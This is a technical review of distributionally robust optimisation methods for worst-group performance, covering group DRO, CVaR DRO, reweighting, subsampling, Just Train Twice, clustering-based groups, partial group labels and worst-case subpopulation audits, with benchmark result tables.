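| Training | New majority example | New minority example |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 examples, no penalty, any positive fixed weights | 0.85 | −0.42 |
| Five examples from each group, no penalty | 0.09 | 0.09 |
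| All 100 examples, strong penalty, equal weight per example | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| All 100 examples, strong penalty, equal weight per group | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Without a penalty, the model fits all 100 labels exactly but misclassifies every new minority example. It relies on the background for most of its output and uses the private features to correct its output on the five minority training examples. These features contribute 1.42 to the output on each of those five, compared with 0.15 on each majority training example. Giving the minority more weight makes the model memorise the five sooner but does not change the final parameters.

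Discarding 90 majority examples changes the final parameters because it changes which inputs the model can combine. The background then no longer predicts the label, and the model stops using it. Idrissi and colleagues give the same explanation for why subsampling can work without regularisation while reweighting cannot.

The penalty in the last two rows is 100 times the squared size of the parameters, which keeps the outputs far from 1 and −1 even on the training data. With equal weight per example, the model gets the five minority training examples wrong as well. With equal weight per group, it gets both groups right. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks.

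Zhai and colleagues tested their theorem on five handwritten zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The researchers also extended the result to very wide, fully connected neural networks trained with squared loss, provided that the training steps are small and the weights on the examples converge to positive values. Their bound on the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide.

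Classification needs a different argument, because cross-entropy never reaches zero and the parameters keep growing. Only their direction affects the predicted labels. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that this direction approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The weights on the training examples do not affect this limit as long as none of them tends to zero. The result therefore does not cover CVaR DRO, which gives no weight to examples whose loss is below its threshold.

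Regularisation has to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse before the choice of weights can matter much. For wide networks with squared loss, if the penalised model's training loss stays below ε, its outputs differ from those of the unpenalised ERM model by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods still agreed at a penalty coefficient of 0.1, but not at 10, where the training loss stayed above zero.

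These theorems assume linear models or extremely wide networks, and indefinite training. Convergence to the maximum-margin classifier can take far longer than anyone trains. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found it extremely slow even when they retrained only a network's last layer. Slow convergence may explain why group DRO kept an advantage on Waterbirds after fitting every image. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can make reweighting useful on some tasks, but cite earlier comparisons on practical applications in which it helped little.

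They also suggest changing the loss function. The logistic loss falls exponentially as a prediction becomes more confident. If it fell more slowly, as a power of the margin, a linear classifier would converge to a solution that depends on the weights given to the training examples. Another option is to scale the model's outputs differently for different classes, which moves the decision boundary further from the smaller classes.

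### Whether balancing the data is enough

If a regularised model responds to weights, fixed weights may work as well as weights chosen by an adversary. Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with group reweighting and subsampling, and found statistically significant differences only on MultiNLI.

Idrissi and colleagues then excluded early stopping and strong penalties. Average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12.0 for group reweighting, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. This is what the theory predicts, and it makes subsampling a safer choice for anyone who cannot tune the regularisation carefully.

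Early stopping can make reweighting resemble subsampling. Reweighting repeats the rare examples often, so the model may train on all of them several times before it has trained on most of the common ones. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that the best reweighted model on CelebA, which stopped training after about three epochs, had trained on only 44% of the majority examples.

Balancing the classes requires no group labels, but its effect depends on which classes contain the rare groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trained more recent image networks, such as ConvNeXt-V2, until they fitted the data almost completely. Giving the rarer class more weight raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA at first, but the gain later disappeared, probably because the network memorised the few blond men. With BERT on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy also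 rose at first and the gain later disappeared.

Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so equalising the two classes cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues did better on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding only some of the larger class and correcting the remaining imbalance with weights.

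### Finding the hard examples once

Liu and colleagues use the errors of an early-stopped model in place of group labels. Their method, Just Train Twice, has two stages:

1. Train an ERM model for a limited number of epochs and record which training examples it misclassifies.
2. Train a new model on the same data, with each recorded example repeated a fixed number of times.

The first model has to stop training early because a fully trained one would make no errors to record. On Waterbirds, where it trained for 50 epochs, it misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the recorded examples, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

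The method seems to work by finding the right groups rather than particular photographs. When the researchers replaced every recorded example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. Leaving out the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, although their background matches their label. This drop could be because waterbirds are the rarer class.

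The next table gives the main comparison. Each cell shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | ERM | CVaR DRO | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 96.0% / 75.9% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 82.5% / 64.4% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 82.0% / 68.0% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
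| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 92.5% / 60.5% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Only group DRO used group labels for training. Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, averaged over the four benchmarks, and CVaR DRO closed about 21%. On CelebA, CVaR DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17.2 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by 13.1 points. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 41.7 points and lowered average accuracy by only 2.7.

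Liu and colleagues argue that much of CVaR DRO's poor performance comes from repeatedly changing which examples it emphasises. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples it gave weight to, and at times it gave weight to only 20% of that group. On CelebA, the best level α was 0.00852, almost exactly the share of blond men in the data, but CVaR DRO gave weight to only 13% of them, while Just Train Twice emphasised nearly 95%. On MultiNLI, CVaR DRO emphasised the worst group less and less as training went on.

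To test this explanation, the researchers updated Just Train Twice's record of errors during the second stage of training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 72.1% with one every 20, similar to that of CVaR DRO. Less frequent updates did no harm, with accuracy at 86.8% for an update every 30 epochs and 88.6% for one every 50.

Fitting every training example probably contributes to the problem. Once the network has memorised a photograph of a waterbird on land, its loss on that photograph is low, so CVaR DRO shifts weight to other examples, even if the network still cannot recognise waterbirds on land in new photographs. Just Train Twice keeps giving the photograph extra weight because it recorded the error before the network memorised the photograph.

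The advantage over ERM is less certain than these results suggest. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods equally thoroughly, average worst-group accuracy was 74.1% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for ERM. Most of the change from the earlier results was on CelebA, where their ERM model reached 79.7% instead of 47.2%. Just Train Twice was still 6.5 points ahead of ERM on CivilComments. Reweighting the classes, which also needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2% and took about half as long per epoch.

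### The group labels used for tuning

Liu and colleagues chose the settings for every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice therefore needed group labels for validation, though not for training. The next table shows worst-group accuracy when they chose the settings by average accuracy instead.

| Method | Waterbirds: tuned on worst group | Waterbirds: tuned on average | CelebA: tuned on worst group | CelebA: tuned on average |
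|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

The results without validation groups are close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ERM under standard training. Tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker penalties and longer training, which let the network fit every training example and removed most of the benefit of reweighting. The DORO experiments on CelebA had a similar outcome.

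Idrissi and colleagues found large losses for every method. The table gives their worst-group accuracies, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned on worst group | Tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
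| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

An ERM model tuned with group labels on the validation set did better than group DRO tuned without them. A few group labels used to choose the settings can therefore help more than group labels on the whole training set. Anyone with a group-labelled training set could hold out part of it for tuning, so the last column matters most for methods that train without group labels.

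The validation set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. Waterbirds makes this easier than usual, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation set. About 13 of the 119 images would show a waterbird on land, compared with one or two in 119 random training images.

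Without group labels, Yang and colleagues choose models by their accuracy on the worst class. This avoids models that neglect a rare class, but it can still select a model that does badly on a rare group within that class. Only 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set are men, so a model's accuracy on the blond class depends little on how well it classifies them.

Newer papers distinguish these cases more clearly. *ProME* (2026) separates methods that use group labels for training, methods that use validation groups only to choose a model, and methods that also fit a model to the validation groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) objects that many evaluations assume the validation labels include every relevant group. Tuning on known groups does not ensure good performance on groups that nobody has identified.

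### Newer pretrained models

Many recent comparisons still use the older networks. *ProME* uses ResNet-50 and BERT on three of its four benchmarks, and Park and colleagues use them too. They call group DRO with early stopping the method's most competitive variant, which agrees with the 2019 results.

Better pretraining can reduce the need for group labels, because training starts from features that already separate the object from its background. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, tested DINOv2, a family of image networks pretrained without labels. They trained only a linear classifier on each network's fixed features, either in the ordinary way or on equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracies for a network with 21 million parameters and one with 1.1 billion. The two Spawrious benchmarks also contain misleading backgrounds.

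| Benchmark | Small network: ordinary | Small network: balanced | Large network: ordinary | Large network: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 90.4% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 74.9% | 77.7% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 73.9% |
| MetaShift, cat or dog | 56.0% | 54.5% | 76.8% | 74.2% |

On Waterbirds, the larger network without group labels did better than ResNet-50 with group DRO did in any of the comparisons above. Balancing the groups added only 3.6 points for the larger network, compared with 17.7 for the smaller one. But balancing still added 21.5 points on the harder version of Spawrious, so the Waterbirds result does not show that pretraining has solved the problem. The main comparison does not include CVaR DRO or group DRO on these networks, so it does not show whether either would have done better than simple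 balancing.

LaBonte and colleagues found that larger models generally improved worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes.

Retraining only the last layer has become a common alternative to group DRO because it takes little compute and needs group labels only on a held-out set. Hill and colleagues found no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, although researchers had first thought that retraining could help even then. A better-balanced held-out set greatly improved worst-group accuracy. Some versions without group labels seem to work by balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to held-out examples that the first model predicts badly.

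Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, change the features instead of the weights. A maximum-margin classifier relies more on features that vary a lot, because a small parameter on such a feature has a large effect. In the invented data set, the background had this advantage over the bird feature. Whitening removes the advantage without group labels, by giving the features equal variance and making them uncorrelated.

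In the simulation, the misleading feature matched the label in 90% of the training examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it still did much better than ERM when there were more. It also improved results on standard benchmarks. The method depends on the misleading features being the ones that vary most, which is often but not always the case.

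Group DRO can still be useful when people train the whole network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it usually corrected models better than retraining the last layer, although it often needed several hundred epochs and sometimes reduced accuracy on majority groups. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), group DRO gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lower validation losses than ordinary fine-tuning did. A modified version, which limits the group weights and raises them only for groups with excess loss, reduced the average group's validation loss by a further 34.4%. Validation loss can still have plenty of room to fall after a large model has fitted its training set.

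## When named groups give the poorer result

Group DRO needs a list of the groups that matter, a group label for every training example, and enough examples in each group to represent it. If any of these is missing, it can do worse than CVaR DRO and sometimes worse than ERM.

### A sub-population spread across the groups

Suppose 1,000 people fall into two named groups of 500. Each group contains 50 members of a hidden sub-population, on whom the model has a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.2 on everybody else. Both groups then have an average loss of 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, and so does every mixture of them, so group DRO does not reveal the problem. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of the 100 highest losses, which is 2.0.

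The two objectives can therefore select different models. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.6 on the hidden sub-population and 0.4 on everyone else, so that the average loss in both named groups is 0.42. Group DRO still selects the first model, while CVaR DRO selects the second because its objective falls from 2.0 to 0.6. This is an improvement only if the 100 people have something in common. If their losses were high by chance, the CVaR would still be 2.0.

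An uneven split helps group DRO only a little. With 90 of the hidden people in one group and 10 in the other, the group averages are 0.52 and 0.24. The adversary can now put all its weight on the first group, but this raises the hidden people's share of the weight only from 10% to 18%.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. The overall AUC was 0.957, but 48% of the benign images contained a coloured patch that made them easy to recognise. The AUC was 0.922 for images without a patch and 0.875 for those whose lesions had also needed a biopsy. Grouping by diagnosis alone would hide this difference.

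### Weighting the wrong groups

Two groups can differ in performance without being the right groups to reweight. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* gives the example of a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and that the model used them to predict disease. When they balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

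The paper recreates this pattern in four data sets. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs. The presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other in the training data, but is unrelated to the diagnosis in the test data. Patients for whom it doesn't match make up 12.5% of the training data. An adversary limited to groups by sex can raise their share of the weight only to 20%, while one using groups that combine the diagnosis with the pacemaker can raise it to 50%, their share of the test data.

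The next table gives the model's accuracy on the sex (the second attribute) for which it was less accurate, and the gap in accuracy between the two sexes. Each figure is an average over the four data sets and, except for ERM, over two training methods, group DRO and balanced sampling.

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute, such as sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
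| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Label and misleading attribute | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Label and both attributes | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by sex alone was therefore a poor way to help the worse-served sex. The drop from 70.5% to 69.4% is within the variation between runs. However, in 10 of 16 experiments, a set that included two other training methods, grouping by the second attribute reduced overall test performance. Splitting the useful groups more finely made no significant difference. If the groups stay reasonably large, adding a doubtful attribute seems less risky than leaving out an important one.

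### A list with one misleading feature missing

Correcting one misleading feature can make a model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a data set called UrbanCars. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Neither matches in only 0.25% of them.

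The researchers trained group DRO with labels for the background, the object or both, and used the same labels to decide when to stop training. The accuracies below are calculated from the drops they report. The average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Group labels | Average | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
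| Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With background labels alone, accuracy on images with an unusual object fell 17 points below ERM's, because the object still matches the car in 95% of the images in every group, and therefore in every mixture of the groups. Once the background stops being useful, the object is the easiest remaining clue. An incomplete list still raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points on images where both features were unusual, but labels for both features raised it by 47.

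Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels for training, had the same problem. Training its first model for one epoch made the final model rely less on the background but more on the object, and training the first model for two epochs had the opposite effect.

People may also leave a feature out of their list of groups because they never suspected it mattered. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the model misclassified other objects as cartons.

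### Group labels for part of the data

People may decline to state their race or gender, and labelling every photograph may cost too much. One response is to train group DRO only on the examples that have group labels, but this discards the rest of the data. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, instead let the adversary fill in the missing labels. Their method, Worst-off DRO, minimises

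$$\max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_j \; L_j(\theta; \hat g)$$

where $\hat g$ assigns every example to a group and $L_j(\theta; \hat g)$ is the average loss on group j under that assignment. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the assignments that agree with all the known labels and give each group approximately its known share of the data. If the true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$, the objective can never be lower than that of group DRO with full labels, so a low value guarantees a low loss on every true group.

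The ten losses used earlier (0.1 five times, 0.2, 0.3, 1, 2 and 6) show how labels tighten this guarantee. Suppose the smaller of two groups contains the losses 0.1, 1 and 2. If only the group's size is known, the adversary assigns it the losses 1, 2 and 6, and the objective is their average, 3. A label that places one of the losses of 0.1 in the group lowers the objective to 2.70, and a second label that places the loss of 1 there lowers it to 2.37. With all the labels, it falls to the group DRO objective of 1.03.

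Worst-off DRO is equivalent to group DRO when all examples have group labels, and to CVaR DRO with α equal to the smallest group's share when none do and the group shares are exact. In practice, Lokhande and colleagues let the adversary split an example between groups so that standard software can solve for the assignment. They then alternate between updating the group weights and the model.

The experiments used four data sets with about 90% of the group labels removed: Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of coloured digits, and a version of the Adult income data altered to exaggerate the correlation between group and income. The table gives accuracy on the minority group. The DRO method without group labels trains on examples whose loss exceeds a threshold.

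| | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled minority examples | 5 | 276 | 63 | 62 |
| ERM | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| DRO without group labels | 65% | 10% | 68% | 39% |
| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| Group DRO, all labels | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

Group DRO trained on only the labelled examples did worse than ERM on three of the four data sets. On Waterbirds it had only 508 training images, so part of its deficit probably comes from having less data rather than from the missing labels themselves. Worst-off DRO used all the images and beat ERM on all four data sets, but remained 11 to 31 points behind group DRO with full labels.

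The guarantee also depends on why labels are missing. Lokhande and colleagues estimate the group shares from the labelled examples, which is sound if labels are missing completely at random. If members of a minority withhold their identity more often, the estimate of their share will be too low. The estimates are also subject to sampling error. For a group with five of the 508 labelled photographs, the estimated share is 1.0%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points.

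Training can tolerate some random errors in the group labels. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, results for group DRO and balanced sampling deteriorated when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. Yet with half of them wrong, the lower of the two accuracies for the second attribute was 74.1%, compared with 70.5% for ERM. Systematic errors, such as consistently mistaking one group for another, could do more harm.

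### Groups found by clustering

Sohoni and colleagues infer the groups from the model's own features. They call the method George, and it has three steps:

1. Train an ERM model and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each training example.
2. Within each class, divide the examples into clusters with similar activations.
3. Train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

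If two sub-populations of a class have the same distribution of features, the model must be equally accurate on both, because its predictions depend only on the features. So if its accuracy differs between them, the features must separate them at least partly. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, so the researchers first looked for too many clusters and then filtered out the spurious ones.

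George raised accuracy on the worst sub-population from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with true group labels reached 89.3% on CelebA. Across all four data sets, George reduced the worst sub-population's error by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with true labels.

The shortfall on CelebA came from impure clusters. In every run, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. Upweighting it therefore mostly upweighted blond women. The cluster's average accuracy also understated the model's errors on blond men, since the ERM model was 56.7% accurate on the worst cluster and 40.3% accurate on blond men.

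Better features largely solved this problem. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the features of BiT, a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images, one cluster contained at least 68% of the blond men, and at least 93% of the images in that cluster were of blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%, close to the result with true labels. However, BiT features gave worse results than the ERM model's own features on the other data sets. Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic way to choose between the two sets of features, so someone without group labels would not know which to use.

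Unlike most methods that train without group labels, George also tuned without them, keeping the model with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster. On Waterbirds, choosing the model by its worst accuracy on the true validation groups would have raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 83.8%, so even good clusters did not fully replace a small labelled validation set.

Identifying a group does not guarantee that training can improve performance on it. On the skin lesions, 70% of the runs found a cluster made up mostly of images that had needed a biopsy. But the AUC on those images was 0.876 with George, compared with 0.875 with ERM and 0.875 with group DRO on true labels.

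### Small groups and many groups

Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group, regardless of size, so a group of five photographs can influence training as much as a group of 5,000. A large network can reduce its loss on the five photographs by memorising them, without learning to recognise new ones. If regularisation prevents memorisation, the model may instead adapt to their accidental features.

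With many groups, the largest observed loss is also too high on average, because it is likely to come from a group with an unlucky sample. Suppose a model's true error rate is 20% in every group and each group has 50 examples. The highest observed error rate will average about 26% with 4 groups, 31% with 20 and 35% with 100. An adversary that reacts to these differences is weighting groups according to sampling noise.

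Large data sets can contain too little information about some groups. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied five prediction tasks from hospital records, with groups based on age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The largest data set had 212,140 patients, including 24,638 aged 18 to 30, but only about 170 of these younger patients died in hospital. For predicting in-hospital death in this group, the ERM model's AUC had a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.80.

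Pfohl and colleagues compared ERM with balanced sampling, separate models for each group and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these methods improved on ERM trained on all patients together, whether they measured average performance, the worst group or each group separately. Two of the group DRO versions adjusted the losses for group size, in opposite directions, but neither solved the problem.

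Group DRO did the most damage when patients were grouped by age, and it particularly worsened predictions for younger patients. Groups with more deaths generally had higher losses, so high loss partly reflected how hard the outcome was to predict. Subtracting an estimate of that difficulty reduced the damage but did not improve on ERM. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improvements may require more data from the affected groups or more informative measurements.

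A less extreme objective can help when a few groups are unreliable. Algorithms that generate groups automatically may produce some "outlier" groups, and Soma and colleagues point out that these can make the group DRO objective trivial. For example, if one group of mislabelled examples has a loss of 3.0 under every model and all other groups have lower losses, the group DRO objective is 3.0 for every model.

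Averaging the losses of the three worst groups can distinguish two models with the same worst-group loss. If that loss is 3.0 and the next two are 0.9 and 0.8 under one model and 0.5 and 0.4 under the other, the averages are 1.57 and 1.30. This objective is CVaR at level 3/m, applied to m equally weighted groups instead of to examples. Soma and colleagues also allow decreasing weights, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three highest group losses.

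Averaging over the worst few groups gives a weaker guarantee for any single group. If losses are never negative and the three worst groups have an average loss of 1.0, one of them can still have a loss of 3.0. Averaging is therefore a poor choice if the worst group is a real population that needs protection.

### Auditing a model instead of training it

DRO over arbitrary sub-populations can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, whether or not it works as a training method. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* notes that US regulators have authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, and that poor performance is especially hard to detect in subgroups that nobody has defined. Auditing a model on new data also avoids the problem of interpolation, since a model that has memorised its training examples can still have high losses on new ones. A false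 alarm in an audit leads to an investigation, but in training it can make the model worse.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose such an audit. The user chooses attributes Z, such as age, race or the location of a photograph. Let μ(Z) be the model's expected loss on examples with those attributes. The audit estimates the highest expected loss on any sub-population defined by Z with at least a share α of the data:

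$$W_\alpha = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z) - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

Duchi and colleagues use the same objective to hide labels from the adversary, but with the full input in place of the chosen attributes Z. If Z contains every input and the label, and these determine the loss, the objective becomes ordinary CVaR. With fewer attributes, chance differences between similar people average out.

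In the example of two groups of 500, the audit at α = 0.1 gives 0.38 if Z includes only the named group, and 2.0 if Z also includes an attribute that identifies the hidden people. If the high losses are due purely to chance, no attribute predicts them and the audit still gives 0.38. The audit can therefore distinguish a real sub-population from noise, but only by using recorded attributes.

The difficulty is that an auditor observes individual losses and not μ(Z). Li, Namkoong and Xia divide the audit data into several parts and repeat the following steps, holding out a different part each time:

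1. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the audited model's loss from Z.
2. Mark the share α of attribute values with the highest predicted losses.
3. On the held-out part, compute the tail average of the predicted losses.
4. Add a correction, which is the average of (actual loss − predicted loss)/α over the held-out part, counting unmarked examples as zero.

They then average the results. If exactly a share α of the held-out examples is marked, the corrected estimate is the average actual loss on those examples. Suppose the second model predicts an average loss of 1.5 for the marked tenth, but their actual losses average 1.2. The correction is −0.3, which brings the estimate down to 1.2. Because other data determined which examples to mark, the auditor has not selected people because their own losses happened to be high. An imperfect selection tends to miss some of the worst-served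 people and so understate the problem.

The correction also makes the estimate's error shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and gives valid confidence intervals in large samples, even if the error in the predicted losses shrinks more slowly, at a rate slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$. When there are many attributes, the error bound for training against the same kind of worst case shrinks much more slowly.

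Users who cannot choose α can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the model meets it. For the hidden sub-population, with Z identifying its members, $W_\alpha$ is 0.2 + 0.18/α when α is at least 0.1. If the limit is 0.5, the smallest acceptable α is 0.6, so the model is certified only for sub-populations that include at least 60% of the people.

Li, Namkoong and Xia audited models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. When they used all the patients' recorded features as Z, linear regression did about as well as random forests and other complex models, even on the worst 5% of patients. But losses for the worst 5% were up to six times the average under these models. This was a reason to keep the simplest model, though none of the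 models was reliable for everybody.

A second audit compared four networks that classify land use in satellite images. On images from before 2014, all four were 59% to 61% accurate. A DenseNet trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) had the lowest average loss. IRM penalises features whose best classifier differs between predefined parts of the training data. The audit instead favoured a network based on CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The researchers then tested the networks on images from 2016 to 2018.

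| Network | Average loss, earlier images | Average loss, later images | Loss on later African images | Accuracy on later African images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68, another image network | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

The network the audit favoured did best on the later images by every measure, although the audit had used only earlier ones. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since there were only four networks and earlier work had already found CLIP to be unusually robust. Even the best network was wrong about most of the later African images.

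### Which formulation does worse, and when

Lokhande and colleagues found that when group DRO had group labels for every example, it outperformed DRO without group labels on all four data sets, by 14 to 41 points. Ignoring group labels therefore makes results much worse when the labels are good and mark the right groups.

With a tenth of the labels, which method did better depended on how many labelled minority examples remained. Group DRO on the labelled data did 21 points worse than DRO without group labels on the task with five such examples, came within a point of it on the tasks with 62 and 63, and did 26 points better on the task with 276. These results fit the expectation that group DRO does worse when it has only a handful of examples from the group it should protect, but the four tasks differ in other ways, so the counts are not thresholds.

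More labels do not help if they describe the wrong attribute. On UrbanCars, group DRO did worse than ERM on images with unusual objects when every training image had a background label but no object label. Neither that experiment nor the one with groups by sex included CVaR DRO, so they do not show that it would have done better. CVaR DRO does do better in the constructed example with 100 hidden people, provided that those people share something the model can learn. If their losses are high by chance, it does worse, because it loses accuracy on the other 900 people in trying to lower losses that no model can predict.

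## Formulations between arbitrary sub-populations and fixed groups

Several uncertainty sets lie between those of CVaR DRO and group DRO. Depending on the set, the adversary may base the weights on the inputs without the labels, the topic of a text, the source of the data, or a group plus limited changes inside it. Each restriction rules out some implausible worst cases but requires knowledge that CVaR DRO does not need.

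### Selecting by input

For the adversary that cannot see the labels, described earlier, Duchi and colleagues also write the objective with a function h, where h(x) is the share of the examples with input x that the adversary selects:

$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\max_{0 \le h(x) \le 1} \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,(\ell - \eta)\big] \Big\}$$

Because h depends only on x, the adversary must take the good and bad outcomes at each input in their natural proportions. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a 5% risk of a complication, ordinary CVaR at α = 0.05 is 3.0, the loss on the 50 patients who have a complication. If all the patients have identical records and the adversary cannot see the labels, the objective falls to the expected loss of 0.20.

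In most data sets no two records are identical, so an unrestricted h could equal 1 on the 50 patients with complications and 0 on the rest, which reduces the objective to ordinary CVaR. One remedy is to collect several labels for each input. With m labels for each of n inputs, the error in the estimated objective is at most of order $1/(\alpha\sqrt{\min(m,n)})$. This is possible when people annotate images or text, but not with patients, who each have only one outcome.

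The other remedy is the smoothness assumption mentioned earlier. Stated exactly, the expected losses at two inputs may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. Duchi and colleagues then require h to be smooth as well. In the version they recommend, training minimises

$$\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big(\ell_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (B_{ij} - B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2\Big)^{1/2} + \frac{\kappa}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i - x_j\|\,B_{ij}\Big]$$

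over the model, the threshold η and the non-negative numbers $B_{ij}$, apart from a small floor on the expression in square brackets. $B_{ij}$ is the amount of loss moved from example i to example j, at a price that rises with the distance between them. The constant κ is proportional to L, and users tune it on held-out data.

If one patient has a loss of 3.0 and 19 close neighbours have losses of 0.05, moving loss between them incurs little penalty and brings all 20 to about 0.20. A region where every loss is high has no low losses nearby to average with, so its losses remain high. At κ = 0, every loss becomes the overall average and the method is ERM. When κ is very large, no loss moves and the method is a form of chi-square DRO.

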